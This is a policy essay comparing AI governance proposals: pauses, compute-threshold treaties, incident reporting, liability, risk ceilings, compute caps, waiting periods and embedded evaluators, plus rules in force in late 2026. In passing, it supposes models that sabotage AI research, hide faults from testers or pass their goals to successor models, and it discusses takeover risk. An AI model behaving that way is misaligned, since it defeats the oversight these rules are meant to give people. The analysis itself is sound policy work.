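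Gan (2026) models the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk it creates. Three competing companies finish in 18 months, while the pace that would be best for them jointly takes 69 months. If one company slows to that pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so acting alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them. The result supports Alexander's doubts about stopping alone, but Irving proposes only a temporary pause, which would also show whether rivals were willing to follow. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* similarly argues that Anthropic's warning leaves out many of the effects a pause could have.

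Both plans require difficult judgments. Irving's company has to decide whether its rivals are really slowing down. Alexander's companies have to know how far ahead they are and recognize the last safe moment to stop. Each month of Irving's pause also uses up part of the lead that Alexander wants to save, so their dispute depends partly on whether researchers learn more from an early pause or a late one.

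Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback amounts to acceleration, because it has companies rush to build dangerous AI on the grounds that they consider themselves the good guys. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says that a mutual pause is his first choice, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange one among themselves. If they failed, their efforts to build a lead would only have brought the danger closer.

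Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause will probably not happen and that a fallback is therefore important. But he expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help the fallback as well, though he is unsure.

### What happens when a pause ends

If companies keep buying chips during a pause in AI development, they will have much more computing power when they resume. With this surplus, called an overhang, they may rush through the most dangerous stage. One participant in a discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* warned that powerful AI might then arrive later but leave people less time to deal with it.

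Gan's first paper finds that faster research after a pause can lower the risk of catastrophe. In its scenario, a company's computing power quadruples during a year's pause, which doubles the speed of its research. Even if nobody learns anything about safety, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the company later spends less time with very dangerous models.

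But this assumes that each step is equally risky at any speed. A company moving twice as fast has less time to notice that something is wrong. If this doubled the risk of each step, the 10% step in the first example would become 20%, and safety research would have to halve the risk just to return it to 10%.

A regulator can reduce this danger by limiting how fast companies may resume, as Gan's main policy does by holding them to the original schedule. The regulator must still be able to enforce the limit when they resume, so a pause that collapses is more dangerous than one that ends in planned stages. The AI Futures Project warns that AI could advance very quickly if an international agreement ended with a large stock of unused computing power.

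wolajacy has the opposite worry, that a pause would frighten investors away and leave AI to advance only as fast as chips improved. Grace compares this fear to that of a burning person who won't let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again.

The overhang and the lost investment are unlikely to be equally serious after the same pause. Chips pile up only if investors keep paying for them, in which case development can easily restart. If investors leave, there is less computing power for a sudden jump, but also less for safety research. A company whose computing power had not grown during the pause would need half of it, instead of an eighth, to follow the original schedule. Announcing in advance when a pause will end would give investors a reason to stay, but it would also encourage companies to stockpile chips, so the announcement should include a limit on how fast companies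 may resume development.

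## The rules that follow from each view

Every rule proposed for AI, including a limit on how fast companies may resume development, needs someone to write it and someone to check that companies follow it. The rules differ most in how they treat a danger nobody has listed. A ban stops the activity that might produce the danger, pacing rules leave more time to notice it, and response rules take effect once it has begun to do harm.

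### A ban under treaty

MIRI has drafted a treaty for the halt it wants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include almost every country. The trigger is the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in single arithmetic operations:

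| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

A stricter limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Companies could keep running their existing models and developing narrow systems, such as software for self-driving cars.

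The ban applies even if nobody has identified a specific danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the limit low and would treat any unauthorized training above it as an attempt to build superintelligence. The treaty protects people only against dangers that come from further training, so it doesn't address a fault in an existing model that appears after years of wide use.

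Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and officials would follow new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone who secretly linked 20 such sets could do it in about five weeks, so the limit also covers chips that work together over a network.

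Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so counting chips is not enough. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. They would therefore restrict research on new AI methods too, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. But they concede that a new method needing few chips could defeat the treaty.

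The draft does not specify the terms for lifting the ban. They might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project to continue development under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that this could take decades.

A treaty may not hold that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries whose stocks of chips keep growing. The later a country cheats, the more chips it has, and the faster it can reach the level at which both sides stopped. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The other country then has less time to respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. After 18.9 months, enough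 monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. The agreement lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never works if it costs twice as much.

These dates come from an invented scenario, but they point to a weakness in MIRI's draft, which tracks new chips without stopping factories from making them. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that supply them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI.

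They also warn that the ban has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them, which would require much more intrusive inspections. The break-ins of 2026 strongly suggest that a model dangerous for hacking has already been trained.

### Reporting, liability and resilience

Supporters of iterative deployment would let developers release most models without asking permission. Their rules are meant to expose harm quickly and make someone responsible for correcting it.

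Anthropic has proposed a law under which frontier developers would report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. According to The Decoder, the proposal also includes penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers. Reporting can reveal a danger nobody had listed, provided that the form allows events that fit no category. A rule limited to serious incidents would miss the small, odd failures that often give engineers their first sign of a dangerous combination. Fifteen days is soon enough for other developers to learn from an incident, but much too late to protect the next victim of an attack that spreads in seconds, so urgent cases need a faster channel. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has taken towards an incident hotline with China.

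Monitoring after release makes the developer responsible for looking for harms, since users may not notice a harm or know where to report it. Developers would have to keep records long enough to search them again when a new kind of harm is discovered, as Anthropic's late discovery of its January incident shows. The rule is of little use for models that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot monitor the copies.

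Disclosure to defenders means telling the people who would have to repair a weakness about it before attackers can exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this voluntarily with the weaknesses they found in cryptography. A legal duty would have to specify whom to tell and how soon, because the government lost about a month with Mythos. It would also have to limit how many people learn the details, since a rumor was enough to help attackers find the flaw in PHP. The duty covers only what the developer has discovered, but that can include dangers nobody else had identified.

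Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Strict liability suits unforeseen risks better because it gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

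But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $500 million (1% of $50 billion), so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers could price the danger, which they would have to do by imagining it, as they did with the car bomb in Atlanta. Neither liability nor insurance helps if the damage leaves nobody alive to sue.

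Societies can invest in resilience, such as spare hospital beds and quick software repairs, without first listing the dangers. Scher and colleagues call this a noble aim but do not think it is enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favor the attacker. Others may eventually favor the defender, but only after a dangerous period, as with software flaws in 2026. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one technology too dangerous and too hard to defend against. This is an argument for limiting development as well as investing in resilience. Spare beds and faster repairs would still help with the many lesser dangers people face.

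### Rules that set the pace

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Leicht expects governments to attempt it anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Four designs for pacing are now fairly concrete.

**Safety cases with a risk ceiling.** The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a plan in which several outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees do. Each assessor would use the company's safety case to estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates. If the average exceeded the ceiling, the company would have to reduce the risk.

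The plan gives 1% a month for each company as an example of a ceiling. If three companies stayed at that level for 17 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 40%. The group concedes that this is enormously high, but doubts that the United States could do much better alone.

A ceiling on risk is attractive because it rewards anything that makes a company safer, whereas a simple speed limit would only slow the company down. To stay under the ceiling, a company could switch to a less efficient but safer kind of model, or withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor.

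Assessors can account for dangers nobody has listed only by adding a margin based on judgment. Averaging their estimates helps a little. If three assessors with equal weight put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.4% and 3%, the average is 1.2%, so one high estimate can push the company over the ceiling, whether that assessor has noticed something the others missed or is simply mistaken.

**Limits on computing power.** *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's illustration, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. A cap would limit the capability share to, say, 15%, and the company would move the excess to serving customers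 and safety research. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count towards the cap, so a company could not get around it by renaming its projects.

Such a cap slows research without stopping it. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces the computing power for research by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15% of the total will match the original amount after about a year. From then on, the company's computing power for research stays about a year behind where it would have been without the cap.

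The group's earlier plan would instead set minimum shares for customers (70%, for example) and safety research (25%). Companies would have to publish nearly everything they produced with the safety share. A company that secretly used that share for capability research would be giving its discoveries to competitors, so auditors would not have to decide which research was really about safety. But safety researchers might hold back their most relevant work to avoid revealing company secrets, so the AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and adjusting the rules before raising it.

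A waiting-period rule would make a company wait a set time before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months. The public would then probably get each model before the company used it for its own research, and models able to sabotage that research would have no chance to do so until later.

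The wait also gives people time to discover faults that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a model has a fault that appears once a year on average. The chance that it appears during the wait is 4% for 14 days, 22% for 90 days and 53% for nine months. If people use the model ten times as much, the chance for 14 days rises to 32%. People are therefore likely to find more faults if they use the model during the wait, but a fault that the model deliberately hides may not appear however long they wait.

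Embedded evaluators would be outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would judge whether its safety practices are good enough and whether it follows them. By reading internal messages and attending meetings, they may notice problems that no test was designed to find. Permanent evaluators would also have more time than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack and, if the law guaranteed it, a wider remit.

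Evaluators may go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. Anthropic's proposed law would therefore require evaluators to be rated and assigned to companies, according to The Decoder, and would bar evaluators with other financial ties to the developer.

### Why start with computing power?

The AI Futures Project called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system but does not want to begin with one. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, November 2026), published on the group's blog, explains why. Under the kind of rule Westover discusses, before deploying a model, a company has to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If the company cannot convince them, it has to halt development.

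Westover objects that such a rule may take effect too late, because slowing down may take longer than expected. The rule also does not cover dangers that do not come from deploying a model. For example, thieves might steal a company's algorithms and build something harmful with them.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgments while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval.

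The rule that relies most on risk estimates is weakened most when those estimates leave dangers out. Suppose the ceiling on risk is 1% a month, a company's listed dangers add up to 0.6%, and dangers nobody has thought of add another 2%. The company passes, although its true risk is 2.6%. A 15% cap on computing power would slow the company by the same amount whether or not anyone had thought of those dangers.

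Choosing the cap still requires some view of the danger, since it isn't obvious whether 15% is low enough. A cap also slows harmless research as much as dangerous research, and lets a company keep working towards a model that everyone can see is unsafe. By the group's own account, most of the time gained by a fixed share comes while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is less useful.

Gan finds a further reason to prefer limits on computing power if a rival country is racing. In the model, a risk ceiling and a ban on using the newest models for research make the leading country safer but raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader mostly towards the end, when a less careful rival can catch up with very capable systems. Requirements to spend computing power on other things spread the delay more evenly. The result depends on the scenario's invented numbers, including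 how fast the rival copies the leader.

Amodei puts more weight on letting the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power too, despite expecting bitter arguments over individual decisions. The two rules work well together because a cap can set the ordinary pace of development without a risk estimate, and the government can block a particular model when there is clear evidence against it.

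### How much time would the rules buy?

The AI Futures Project has used its own forecasting methods to estimate the delay from several of these rules:

| Rule | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | AI does all AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI can do nearly all office work | 4 weeks |
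| 60–90-day waiting period | AI does all AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Very rapid AI-driven progress | 1 year |

These figures are model outputs, and nobody has checked them against a real slowdown. Lifland describes the figures for waiting periods as the middle of a very wide range. The 60–90-day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year also assumes a start in January 2027, and they call it rough. They do not think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to prepare stronger rules, such as MIRI's treaty.

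The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's estimate. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close the race is. Both can be right, since one company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the whole field reaches a dangerous level.

### What is in force in December 2026

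European rules come closest to requiring developers to look for unforeseen risks. Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look systematically for other large-scale risks from their models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies either way, and following the Code is one way to show that they comply. The promise to look for other risks improves on the companies' own frameworks, almost all of which scored zero on finding unknown risks in 2025, but it cannot ensure that anyone finds them.

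California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Lawfare notes that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act place their obligations on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies, although startups say they still bear the burden. It would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

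At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
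2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and adds that models should not break into systems in unintended ways. Companies had reported several such break-ins over the summer, so the accord included that danger only after it had occurred. The general duty to monitor alignment is broader and might catch new dangers.

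The accord is not legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

Anthropic has gone further on its own, with steps it could reverse at any time. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic is also trying out the 14-day waiting period, has paused new launches and has begun working with embedded evaluators. A reader of Krym's post thought the delay was only part of what Anthropic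 was giving up, because it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Amodei wants Congress to turn such steps into law and to leave states free to go further in most areas. In June he asked for mandatory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Tests limited to those four areas would miss other kinds of danger, but the evaluators he now wants inside every frontier company might notice them.

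The laws in Europe and California mostly require companies to look for dangers and report what they find. They don't set a numerical limit on risk, cap the computing power used for capability research, or make a company wait before using a new model to build the next one.

### Which rules need one view to be right?

People can support a rule without thinking it is enough. MIRI, for example, could accept incident reporting while still wanting a ban. In the table, "all three" means supporters of every view could back the rule without giving up their main argument.

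| Rule | Precaution | Iterative deployment | Pacing | Who can support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and monitoring after release | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Early disclosure to defenders | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes, if it does not stop most releases | Yes | All three |
| Investment in resilience | Yes, but not enough | Yes | Yes | All three |
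| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Audited reports on the use of computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Waiting periods | As a first step | Perhaps, if short | Yes | Possibly all three, since the rule has little effect if AI does not speed up AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Only if very low | Only for catastrophic risks | Yes | Depends on the ceiling and on trust in the estimates |
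| Cap on computing power for capability research | As a first step | No | Yes | Needs the pacing view to be right that extra time makes people safer |
| Ban under treaty until researchers show that superintelligence is safe | Yes | No | Only if slower development is still too dangerous | Needs the precautionary view to be right |
| Release of new frontier models without outside approval | No | Yes | No | Needs iterative deployment to be right that people can correct the mistakes |
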